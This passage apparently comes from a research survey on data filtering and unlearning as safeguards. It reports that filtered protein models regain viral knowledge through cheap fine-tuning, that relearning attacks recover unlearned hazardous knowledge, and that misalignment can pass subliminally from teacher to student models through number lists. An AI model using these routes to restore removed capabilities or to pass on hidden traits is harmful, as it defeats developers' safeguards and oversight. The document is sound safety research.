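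It is less clear that the wide filter is harmless to biologists. The relatives of viral proteins make up only about 4% of the non-viral sequences. If the model had become 0.1 nats worse at predicting them, its average loss on a representative sample of non-viral proteins would have risen by 0.004 nats, which is too little to stand out. A researcher who studies the human relatives of viral proteins would want a separate test on those proteins.

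Larger models inferred more about viruses from the proteins of other organisms, but filtering also lowered their performance on viral proteins more. This is because unfiltered models learn from the viral proteins themselves and improve quickly with size. From the smallest to the largest size, mutation correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071, or 36% as much, for models trained without any viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

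### A loss concentrated in one family

The effects behind these averages varied widely between virus families. Among families with at least 20 test sequences, one accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's extra loss. In the mutation test, it was the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had done any damage. Its six experiments account for just over half of the total drop in that test. The average drop across the other 25 was about 0.07, compared with 0.124 overall.

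The unfiltered models were best at this family, and across families, filtering tended to do more damage where the unfiltered model had been better, since it could take away little where the model had never learned much. At 650 million parameters, the extra loss was 0.361 nats for human-infecting viruses that are not on official lists of dangerous pathogens, but only 0.070 for most of those that are. A developer who looked only at the average for all viruses would overestimate how much the filter had weakened the model on the listed ones, which matter most.

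Filtering might reduce a better model's performance more. ESM-2 is weak on viral proteins compared with other protein models, and Maiwald and colleagues trained it for less than a third as many steps as its original developers did. The gap between their filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when training stopped. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so the exact differences between sizes are uncertain.

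### Undoing the filter for $80

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. On average, models of every size then predicted both amino acids and the effects of mutations as well as their unfiltered counterparts, although they still did worse in a few individual experiments. The most expensive case was restoring amino-acid prediction in the largest model, which took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The fine-tuning used at most 0.42% as many tokens as the original training.

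At 650 million parameters, recovery raised the model's loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, which is more than the filter had raised it but far less than the gap on viral proteins that fine-tuning closed. Otherwise, the restored model was nearly a full substitute for the unfiltered one. When the researchers trained the largest restored and unfiltered models further on laboratory measurements, the two models' scores on unseen viral experiments were within 0.001 of each other.

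The estimate of $47 to $79 covers computing but not the work of finding and preparing the data. Maiwald and colleagues consider this omission reasonable for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are public, but say it may not be for other kinds of model.

Maiwald and colleagues recovered some of the lost performance by further training the largest model with the widest filter on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before the same training. Most of this gain probably came from learning the task better, because the training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead. On a separate set of viral experiments, the training closed only 33% of the gap.

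*Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* reports a similar effect from distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the predictions of others. The models imitated each other only on human proteins, yet improved more on viral proteins than on other non-human ones. The gains also carried over to ESM3, although its public version had not been trained on viruses. Some of the imitated models had been trained on viral proteins, and their predictions about human proteins may have carried traces of that knowledge. Imitation may instead have made ESM3 better at using what it had already learned. The result does not show which explanation is correct, but a developer who filters a model's data should also consider which models it later learns from.

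### How far retraining carries over

Someone who wants to restore a filtered model's knowledge of one virus may have data only on its relatives. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether such data is enough. They introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests for bio-foundation models, and applied it to the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2.

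The researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on all but one species in a genus (a group of closely related species), then measured its perplexity on the species left out. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and for DNA it is roughly how many letters remain plausible at each position. In both genera they tested, perplexity on the missing species fell within 50 steps to the level for harmless DNA of a kind that Evo 2 had trained on. This took less than an hour on one H100.

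Next they left out a whole genus and fine-tuned on the rest of its family. In one family, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity on the missing genus by about 20%, but it remained higher than on the harmless DNA. In the other, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. The missing-genus experiments used at least as many training sequences as the corresponding missing-species ones, so a shortage of data does not explain the contrast.

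Both pairs of experiments are small, and Wei and colleagues had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. The harmless DNA came from bacteria, so matching the perplexity on it does not show that the model predicted sequences from the missing species as well as an unfiltered model would have.

When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data, their 650-million-parameter model got worse mostly at those families, so the families they kept were apparently poor proxies for the ones they removed. *ViroBench* (Dong, 2026) found that models of DNA and RNA get worse as the tested viruses become more distant from familiar ones, and that variety in the training data helps more than size. How well a sequence serves as a proxy thus depends largely on how closely it is related to what was removed. Filtering out a whole family removes most of what a model could learn about it,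 but filtering out one species gives little protection if its close relatives remain.

### Reading Evo 2's internal activity

Wei and colleagues also used a linear probe to test whether Evo 2 already contained knowledge about viruses that did not appear in its output. A model represents each input as a long list of numbers at each layer of its calculation. A linear probe multiplies the numbers in one layer by fixed weights and adds the results to make a prediction. Researchers fit the weights to examples with known answers.

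Evo 2's ordinary scores ranked mutations in human viruses hardly better than chance, with an average correlation of 0.034. Fine-tuning the model on viruses for 2,000 steps raised the correlation to 0.164. A probe of the original model, with no fine-tuning, reached 0.159 on nearly the same experiments, about as well as an unfiltered version of ESM-2 with 650 million parameters. Wei, Siegel and Henderson conclude in a blog post about the work, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, that the dangerous knowledge "was never truly gone".

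The experiment does not establish that much. The researchers trained the probe on 5,600 viral mutations with known effects and used another 1,400 to choose the best layer. The test mutations came from the same 14 experiments, so the probe could have learned which parts of a protein tolerate change and applied this to other mutations in the same places. *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models* argues that scores of this kind depend heavily on features of the datasets. ESM-2 made its predictions without labelled examples, so the comparison favours the probe.

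To allow for this, Wei and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1, a text model of similar size not trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2's probe did 52.8% better, which implies a correlation of about 0.10 for Llama's. A probe on a model of ordinary text, given the same labelled examples, therefore reached roughly two thirds of the correlation of Evo 2's probe. Evo 2 seems to contribute about 0.05 beyond that.

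The knowledge that Wei and colleagues found in Evo 2 may have come from the genes of bacteria, plants and animals in its training data, from which it could have learned which amino acids can generally stand in for others. BLOSUM62 contains that kind of knowledge and scored about 0.17 in Hayes and colleagues' test, which used a similar but not identical set of viral experiments. Hayes and colleagues took a score of 0.17 to mean that essentially no information about the viral families was left, while Wei and colleagues took 0.16 to mean that knowledge had survived the filter. Probing an unfiltered Evo 2 would help to settle the matter, because a much higher score would mean that the filter had removed most of the knowledge the probe could detect.

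A correlation of 0.16 is very weak. If the measurements follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a model with that correlation would pick the more harmful of two mutations about 55% of the time. Wei and colleagues also ignored the sign of each correlation, so a model that ranked the mutations in one experiment backwards would get credit for it. In their blog post, they describe correlations of around 0.2 as far too low for reliable misuse.

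### Whether filtering works

Wei and colleagues write that current filtering "may not be particularly effective", while Maiwald and colleagues call it moderately effective. Both found that inexpensive retraining restores much of the capability that filtering removes, but they differ on how much it removes in the first place. Maiwald and colleagues have much better evidence on this because they trained a matching unfiltered model for every filtered one, whereas Wei and colleagues had to compare Evo 2 with models of other designs. Neither study measured whether a model could help someone cause harm.

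Maiwald and colleagues report that larger models needed a larger share of their original training tokens to recover, and suggest that this trend could become a real obstacle to recovery in much larger models. Rathi found the opposite trend in language models. Converting Maiwald and colleagues' published compute figures into tokens gives, for the viral proteins that recovered most slowly at 650 million parameters, a share of about 0.1% at 150 million parameters and 0.3% at 650 million. At 3 billion, the share can only be placed between 0.25% and 0.42%, because the researchers tested that model only occasionally during fine-tuning. The share clearly rose between the two smaller models, but it may then have levelled off.

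Part of the conflict with Rathi may come from how the two studies set up their models. Maiwald and colleagues trained every size of model on the same number of tokens. Developers of language models usually train larger models on more text, so recovery takes a smaller share of the training tokens even if it takes the same number. Larger protein models also needed more fine-tuning because they started further behind their unfiltered counterparts, although they learned faster from each step.

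The cost starts from $80, even if it keeps rising. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them, and they find it encouraging that their models generalised little from one virus family to another. The results with missing species show that data controls would have to be broad, because withholding the sequences of one dangerous virus would achieve little while its close relatives remained available. No control can recall sequences that are already public.

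## Unlearning: removing knowledge after it has been learned

Each of these filtered models, whether of text or of proteins, needed its own training run. Filtering therefore doesn't help a developer who discovers that a finished model has learned something it shouldn't have, or who is asked to delete someone's personal data from a model already in use. Unlearning is an attempt to remove such information by editing the existing model's weights.

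The usual ideal is $A(D \setminus F)$, a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted documents $F$. Researchers often call retraining the "gold standard", a term that *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) deliberately keeps in quotation marks. Retraining guarantees that the deleted documents had no effect on the weights, but the model may still be able to produce what they contained if other documents imply it.

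Their clearest example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training data include no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but they include people's own photographs from places like Disney World, and the model can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse on request.

The same thing happens with text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), models could still complete some passages word for word after researchers had filtered those passages out of the training data. Given the start of a list of American presidents, one model continued with Jefferson and Madison and their correct terms of office, which also appear in many other documents. Some of the other completions only continued an obvious pattern, such as the alphabet.

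The ideal is also ambiguous, because someone has to choose $F$. Bogen and colleagues ask what a developer should delete to make an image model forget Spiderman. Deleting only the copyrighted pictures would leave photographs of people in Halloween costumes, while deleting everything about spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would ruin the model. For dangerous knowledge, they point out that a school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. Two developers could reasonably choose different sets to delete, and an unlearned model might match a model retrained without one set but not the other.

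The reason for unlearning determines whether matching the retrained model is enough. If a person objects that a company used their data without consent, a model retrained without those data may settle the complaint, even if it can still infer something about that person. The source of weapons knowledge doesn't matter, because a procedure the model derived from textbooks is as dangerous as one it learned from a deleted paper.

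Few unlearning methods for language models try to guarantee the same result as retraining without the removed data. Methods that achieve this exactly, with less computation than retraining, usually have to be built into the original training, so they cannot help with a model that already exists. Bogen and colleagues therefore distinguish removal, which concerns what influenced the weights, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. They class most current methods as suppression and think these are more like training a model to refuse than like removal.

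### How RMU scrambles a subject

The best-known method for removing dangerous knowledge is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with the WMDP test.

RMU changes the activations (the numbers that represent each token) that one layer of the model passes to the next, but only for text from the forget domain. It starts with two copies of the model, one frozen and one to be trained, along with a random direction $u$ and a size $c$, both fixed throughout.

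Training then minimises two terms. The forget term is

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2,$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ stands for the activations of the model in training. It pulls the activations for every token of forget-domain text towards the same meaningless point. The retain term is

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2,$$

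where $h_0(x)$ comes from the frozen copy and $R$ is ordinary text. It holds the activations for everything else where they were. The method minimises $L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$, and a larger $\alpha$ protects general ability at the price of weaker forgetting.

Suppose activations had only two numbers. Sentences about two viruses might start at $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 4)$, and a sentence about baking at $(2, -1)$. If $c\,u$ is $(6, 6)$, training moves both virus sentences close to $(6, 6)$ and leaves the baking sentence where it was. The later layers then receive nearly the same input for both viruses, so they cannot supply the right fact about either, even if their own weights have not changed.

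*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that steering activations this way lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. Retraining would have a different effect. Rathi's filtered models, which had never learned medicine, answered health questions in fluent but mistaken sentences. An early version of Li and colleagues' method aimed at something like ignorance. It took the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", and pushed the model in that direction. RMU replaced this with a random direction.

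It lowers scores very effectively:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Guessing gives 25%. The small losses on MMLU are averages over many subjects and hide large losses in virology and computer security, the two subjects closest to the forget domains. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia text for the retain term, so nothing in the training protected ordinary virology knowledge. They had collected harmless biology papers for this purpose, but found that text so close to the forget domain tended to reteach the model the unwanted material.

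Li and colleagues also tried to recover the removed knowledge. An automated attack that made the original Yi-34B answer a question within 50 steps still produced gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. Linear probes, the simple classifiers trained on a model's activations that Wei and colleagues used on Evo 2, did only slightly better than chance. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that RMU does more than hide knowledge. But RMU scrambles the activations that probes rely on, so a probe cannot detect knowledge in weights that the scrambled activations no longer reach. Li and colleagues concede that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers.

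Later work supports this concession. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), Łucki and colleagues restored most of the hazardous abilities of an RMU model by fine-tuning it on as few as ten unrelated examples. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model virology, so that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

### Telling hidden knowledge from new learning

Fine-tuning on the forget domain itself is harder to interpret, because a model that scores higher afterwards may have either recovered what it knew or learned the subject again. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a test that distinguishes between the two.

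They begin with a definition. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer and $\theta$ the weights of the original model. An unlearning method $U$ has removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0.$$

In other words, if the organisation had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different.

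Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so the test approximates it. Deeb and Roger collect facts that are independent of one another, unlearn all of them, and divide them at random into two groups, $T$ and $V$. They retrain the model on $T$ and test it on $V$. Learning that *Pac-Man* came out in 1980 doesn't help a model work out when King Juan Carlos of Spain took the throne. If retraining on the first date makes the model answer correctly about the second, the second date was still stored in the model, and retraining only removed whatever was blocking access to it.

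The experiments, mostly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, used four sets of facts:

- the years of major events in the twentieth century
- MMLU questions, grouped into categories with little in common
- 785 questions from the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, after a strict filter for overlapping questions
- random years of birth for people with randomly generated names

The model had learned the first three kinds in pretraining, and Deeb and Roger taught it the birthdays by fine-tuning. In each test, they retrained the model on 628 facts and asked it about 157 others. Unlearning used plain sentences while the tests used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not pass by disrupting the model's answers in only one format.

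The paper compares RMU with two other methods. One, gradient difference, runs training in reverse on the forget set, so the model becomes less likely to produce that text, while training normally on the retain set. The other trains the model on wrong answers. The main results include only versions that reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%.

RMU and gradient difference lowered accuracy on the unlearned facts considerably, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. Deeb and Roger then retrained both the unlearned model and the original on $T$, and computed

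$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}.$$

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

This ratio somewhat overstates the attack's success because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the attack would have recovered 27.8 of the 35 points above chance, or 79%. Even so, most of the knowledge was still there after unlearning. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model did no better than chance on the retain questions, retraining still restored much of its accuracy on historical dates.

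RMU failed again on the birthdays, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays could reach 31.2% after the same retraining, so if the original model knew nearly all of them, very little was left to recover. An early draft of the paper reported the opposite. Some names in the dataset accidentally appeared twice with different birthdays, and Deeb and Roger found the mistake after a reviewer asked about duplicates.

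Researchers often test unlearning by fine-tuning a model on invented facts and then trying to remove them, as in TOFU, a widely used test built on fictitious authors. Real dangerous knowledge, however, comes from pretraining. Some researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, in which case many published results are too optimistic.

The test could miss remaining knowledge if unlearning suppresses each fact separately, because retraining on some facts would then not restore the rest. To check this, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew still contained the unlearned facts. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so that the knowledge stayed in place. The model's accuracy was 35% on the unlearned birthdays and 82% on the others. Retraining on some of the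 unlearned birthdays raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%.

A low recovery rate would still not prove that the knowledge was removed. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test could miss facts hidden in different parts of the model. The test also needs independent facts, so it can't measure the removal of skills like programming, where practice on one problem helps with the next.

### Forgetting a fact that others imply

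Even if a method removes a fact from the weights, the model may still know other facts that imply it. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) ask how much else the model must forget. They use the deductive closure $\Omega(K)$ of a set of facts $K$ under a set of rules, which contains the facts in $K$ and everything that follows from them by applying the rules any number of times. A model has deeply unlearned a fact if the fact is not in the closure of what the model still knows.

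Their example is a family in which a model knows three facts:

- $h$: Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.
- $f$: Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.
- $c$: Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross.

One rule is that a man's child is also his wife's child. This is wrong about stepchildren, but the invented family has none. If the model forgets only $c$, it keeps $h$ and $f$, and $\Omega(\{h, f\}) = \{h, f, c\}$. Anyone who asks about Camila's husband and Wyatt's father can then work out $c$, even if the model is bad at combining facts. To forget $c$ properly, the model must also forget at least one of $h$ and $f$, so there are two minimal sets, $\{c, h\}$ and $\{c, f\}$.

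Wu and colleagues score a method by recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set of facts that the model has forgotten, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of the facts outside that set that the model has kept.

| Facts forgotten | Does $c$ still follow? | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | yes | 1/2 | 1 |
| $c$ and $h$ | no | 1 | 1 |
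| $c$, $h$ and $f$ | no | 1 | 0 |

Their test has 100 fictitious people, 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts such as jobs and birthplaces, and 48 rules. The relationships are so densely connected that forgetting one can require forgetting more than ten others. They fine-tuned four language models on the facts, then applied four unlearning methods to 55 target facts, one at a time.

Making a model forget just the target was easy. Gradient ascent, which is reversed training without a retain term, did this without significant loss of other facts. But no method on any model reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. The best accuracy at a recall of at least 0.8 was 0.77, so forgetting a single relationship also erased nearly a quarter of the facts the model should have kept. Accuracy fell much more on other family relationships than on jobs and birthplaces.

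A recall of 0.8 is also a lenient standard. A fact stops following from what the model knows only if the model has completely forgotten some minimal set, which means a recall of 1. At any lower recall, somebody with the rules can still deduce the fact. These were also fine-tuned facts, which Deeb and Roger found easier to remove than pretrained ones.

Strict rules rarely connect facts about the real world, but one fact can still be inferred from others. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a model apparently forgot that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still linked the firm to the company Brookfield Office Properties, and that company to the building, and a second model could infer the deleted fact from these two links. The inference is a good guess rather than a deduction, so a developer who blocked only strict deductions would have missed it.

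*GONE* (2026) finds that common-sense relations are significantly harder to unlearn than specific facts from an encyclopaedia, and suggests that they are embedded more deeply in the weights. They may also be harder to unlearn because so much other knowledge implies them. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes tracing a target fact back to the premises that support it and removing only some of them. This is feasible for a family tree, where the rules connecting the facts are known, but nobody has a list of such rules for virology.

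### Newer methods and how long they last

Unlearning research has grown quickly since 2024, and so has the evidence that good initial scores are weak evidence that a model has forgotten. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tested four methods, including RMU, on the fictitious authors in TOFU. Without any retraining, rephrased and adversarial questions recovered the target information 72.8% to 84.3% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a model that had unlearned nothing.

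*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) finds that the methods that look best before an attack tend to allow the most recovery after it. RMU had brought Zephyr-7B close to chance on the forget domain, but relearning raised its accuracy by 28 percentage points. A model can also recover little because unlearning broke it, as happened with three versions of Llama 3.1, which regained about one point at most. Gradient ascent did similar damage to Zephyr, but relearning partly repaired that model, raising its general accuracy from 26% to 55%. A study that reports slow relearning therefore also has to show that the model is still good at other things.

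Several newer methods are meant to survive retraining. One explanation for fast relearning, which *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* applies to a popular method called NPO, is that unlearning leaves the weights in a narrow valley, where a small step in almost any direction brings the knowledge back. The remedy is to train against the worst nearby step:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \rho} \; L(\theta + \delta),$$

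where $L$ is the unlearning loss, $\delta$ is a change that an attacker might make to the weights, and $\rho$ limits its size. This protects the model against small changes only, and an attacker who trains for longer can leave the region that the method made safe. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) takes another approach. It strips out the patterns of activity that many ordinary texts share before computing each update, so that the update falls on what is specific to the unwanted fact.

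*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports the most striking recent result. After three rounds of relearning on the biology part of WMDP, a Zephyr-7B model treated with the new method still scored 26%, about the same as guessing. With NPO, the score rose from 26% to 51%, and with 60 relearning samples it reached 63%, the same score Li and colleagues found for the untouched model. But 60 samples is a tiny attack compared with the 305 million tokens on which O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models.

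Other gains are more modest. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a training stage after RMU and several other methods. With this stage, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model recovered less of the removed knowledge, both when deliberately retrained and when fine-tuned on harmless instructions, which can bring knowledge back by accident. The model also became better at learning an unrelated task, sorting news articles, so the method had not simply made it hard to train. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) starts every method at about 40% on WMDP, which makes the comparison fairer than letting each start from its own best score. Models treated with its method, LOCUS, generally recovered more slowly than the others, but their scores still rose substantially with more relearning.

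Reports of resistance to fine-tuning warrant caution when only a method's inventors have measured it. Deeb and Roger tried their test on RepNoise, an earlier technique designed to withstand fine-tuning, and searched more widely for effective training settings. The RepNoise model became as accurate as the original model did after the same fine-tuning. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* also proves that a model can contain no information about a dataset and still recover in a single step of fine-tuning. A guarantee of tamper resistance therefore has to account for the attacker's training as well as what the model knows, and passing Deeb and Roger's test would not be enough on its own.

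Post-hoc unlearning remains the weaker option for open-weight models. Filtering held up better than unlearning in Rathi's experiments, and both filtering and removable modules did so in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). Training a new model to imitate an unlearned one can help, but it uses much of the compute that unlearning is meant to save.

A company that keeps its weights closed can use an unlearning method even if it isn't tamper-resistant. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) describes a method called K-FADE. Full fine-tuning can undo it, as it can earlier methods, but the company can store the change K-FADE makes to the weights and apply it again afterwards. This restores most of the forgetting, and does so much more reliably than with the other methods tested. The company could let customers fine-tune its model on their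 own data, then reapply the change before they use the result.

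## Filtering for behaviour rather than knowledge

The filtering and unlearning described so far are meant to keep a model from knowing something. Developers also want to keep a model from behaving in certain ways, such as insulting people, deceiving its users or agreeing to help with a crime. A tendency to behave in such a way is called a disposition, or "propensity", and deleting training text is a much less reliable way to remove a disposition than to remove knowledge.

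A person can know every insult in the language and still be polite. Similarly, a language model that can write a villain's lines in a play need not act like the villain when it answers a customer. Its training text has many kinds of writer and character in it, and it can continue a passage in the voice of any of them. In an idealised form, the probability of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c),$$

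where $c$ is the character whose voice the model adopts. The term $p(y \mid x, c)$ covers what each character knows and would say. The model's disposition depends largely on the weights $p(c \mid x)$. Suppose a deceitful character lies nine times in ten and an honest one never does. Raising the deceitful character's weight from 5% to 50% raises the share of lies from 4.5% to 45%, although the model has learned no new facts.

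A filter can find and delete an obscure laboratory result that appears in only three papers. Deceit is harder to filter out because it appears in novels, court reports, histories and children's stories, and removing all such text would leave a nearly useless corpus. Training on text that does not show a behaviour can also shift a model's weights towards it, if the text hints at which character is speaking, so a disposition may have no distinct set of documents to remove.

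### Toxic text

Developers have long filtered out abusive text in the hope of getting a politer model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this by adding abuse instead of removing it. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The share from 4chan ranged from 0% to 25%. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, and used an automatic tool to score the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts from 0 to 100:

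| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, but after every treatment it was less toxic. Steering made the largest difference. This method finds a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes toxic text from other text, then pushes the activations the other way while the model writes. Weak steering hardly affected how well the 4chan model predicted ordinary text (its loss rose from 2.62 to 2.65). Strong steering raised the clean model's loss from 2.60 to 2.88 and still left it more toxic than the weakly steered 4chan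 model.

Li and colleagues explain this geometrically. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

Pushing a model away from a highly entangled concept also disturbs the concepts that overlap with it. In a toy model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, a rare feature became much less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. Toxicity may likewise be easier to isolate in a model trained on a lot of toxic text, and linear probes for toxicity were slightly more accurate in the model trained on the most 4chan text.

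The benefit of steering shrank when 4chan's share of the training data exceeded 10%. The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. Without steering, an automated search for prompts that elicit harmful answers succeeded on about 80% of requests for both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. That difference could be due to chance, since there were only 200 requests, and such strong steering made the 4chan model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text.

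In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. After the same safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. Differences appeared only when the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety but tends to weaken a model's refusals. The model trained only on documents with a score of 0 then complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for the model trained on unfiltered text.

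Maini and colleagues conclude that a model trained without unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. But the increase is only five points, and the safest documents were also less varied, which might have hurt the model in other ways. Their more impressive result came from adding text. When they rewrote the milder harmful documents in an explanatory form and put them back, compliance fell to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered it to 25.1%, and adding educational texts about why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0%.

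### Why toxicity differs from virology

Filtering for biological knowledge succeeded, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these results differ because giving someone a working procedure requires precise facts, which come from a small subset of documents. Being abusive, or attempting to comply with a harmful request, requires only a certain style of response, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere, including the prompt.

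They tested this on two of the models that Maini and colleagues trained. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning on harmful answers only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was substantially more vulnerable to prompts that included examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. These results support the hypothesis, but both models are small, and the experiment didn't compare knowledge and disposition within a single model.

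Rathi offers an explanation that concerns the safety training instead. Unfamiliar words helped filtered models learn to refuse health questions, but this help is missing for toxicity, because a model trained on polite text has still read most of the words in an abusive message, just not in an abusive context. Rathi's probe results fit this explanation. The probes distinguished medical from non-medical words almost as well in filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the remaining gap narrowed with scale.

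The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that a developer can't assume that a method that works for virology will work for manners.

### Traits passed on through numbers

Toxicity filters can look for abusive documents, but in subliminal learning a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that shows no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, then trained a student on the rest without the instruction. The student, a fresh copy of the teacher's base model, still named owls as its favourite animal much more often than a control student trained on an ordinary model's numbers. They found similar effects when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning, and when the trait was misalignment instead of an animal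 preference.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* extended the experiment to politicians. A student based on Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. A filter would have had very little to detect, since a simple classifier trained to tell the numbers of a teacher that favoured pandas from ordinary ones had an AUC of 0.53, hardly better than guessing. But the effect was inconsistent. Some students named the teacher's animal less often than the control did, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect.

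Part of the signal may be in how often each number appears. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted the first number in each of a biased teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new lists preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models, so the order and context of the numbers must matter in OLMo. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues found the effect depends mainly on the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Hiding those positions from the student mostly removed the effect.

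Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a student sometimes develops a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one. A developer who tests only for the teacher's known trait could therefore miss the change.

### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that makes the result less mysterious. Let the teacher and student start from the same weights, and let $\Delta_T$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On some unrelated input, such as a list of numbers, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to each weight. One training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

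$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is then

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If a single training step moved the teacher towards a preference for owls, the student's change also brings it closer to that preference, or at worst takes it no further away.

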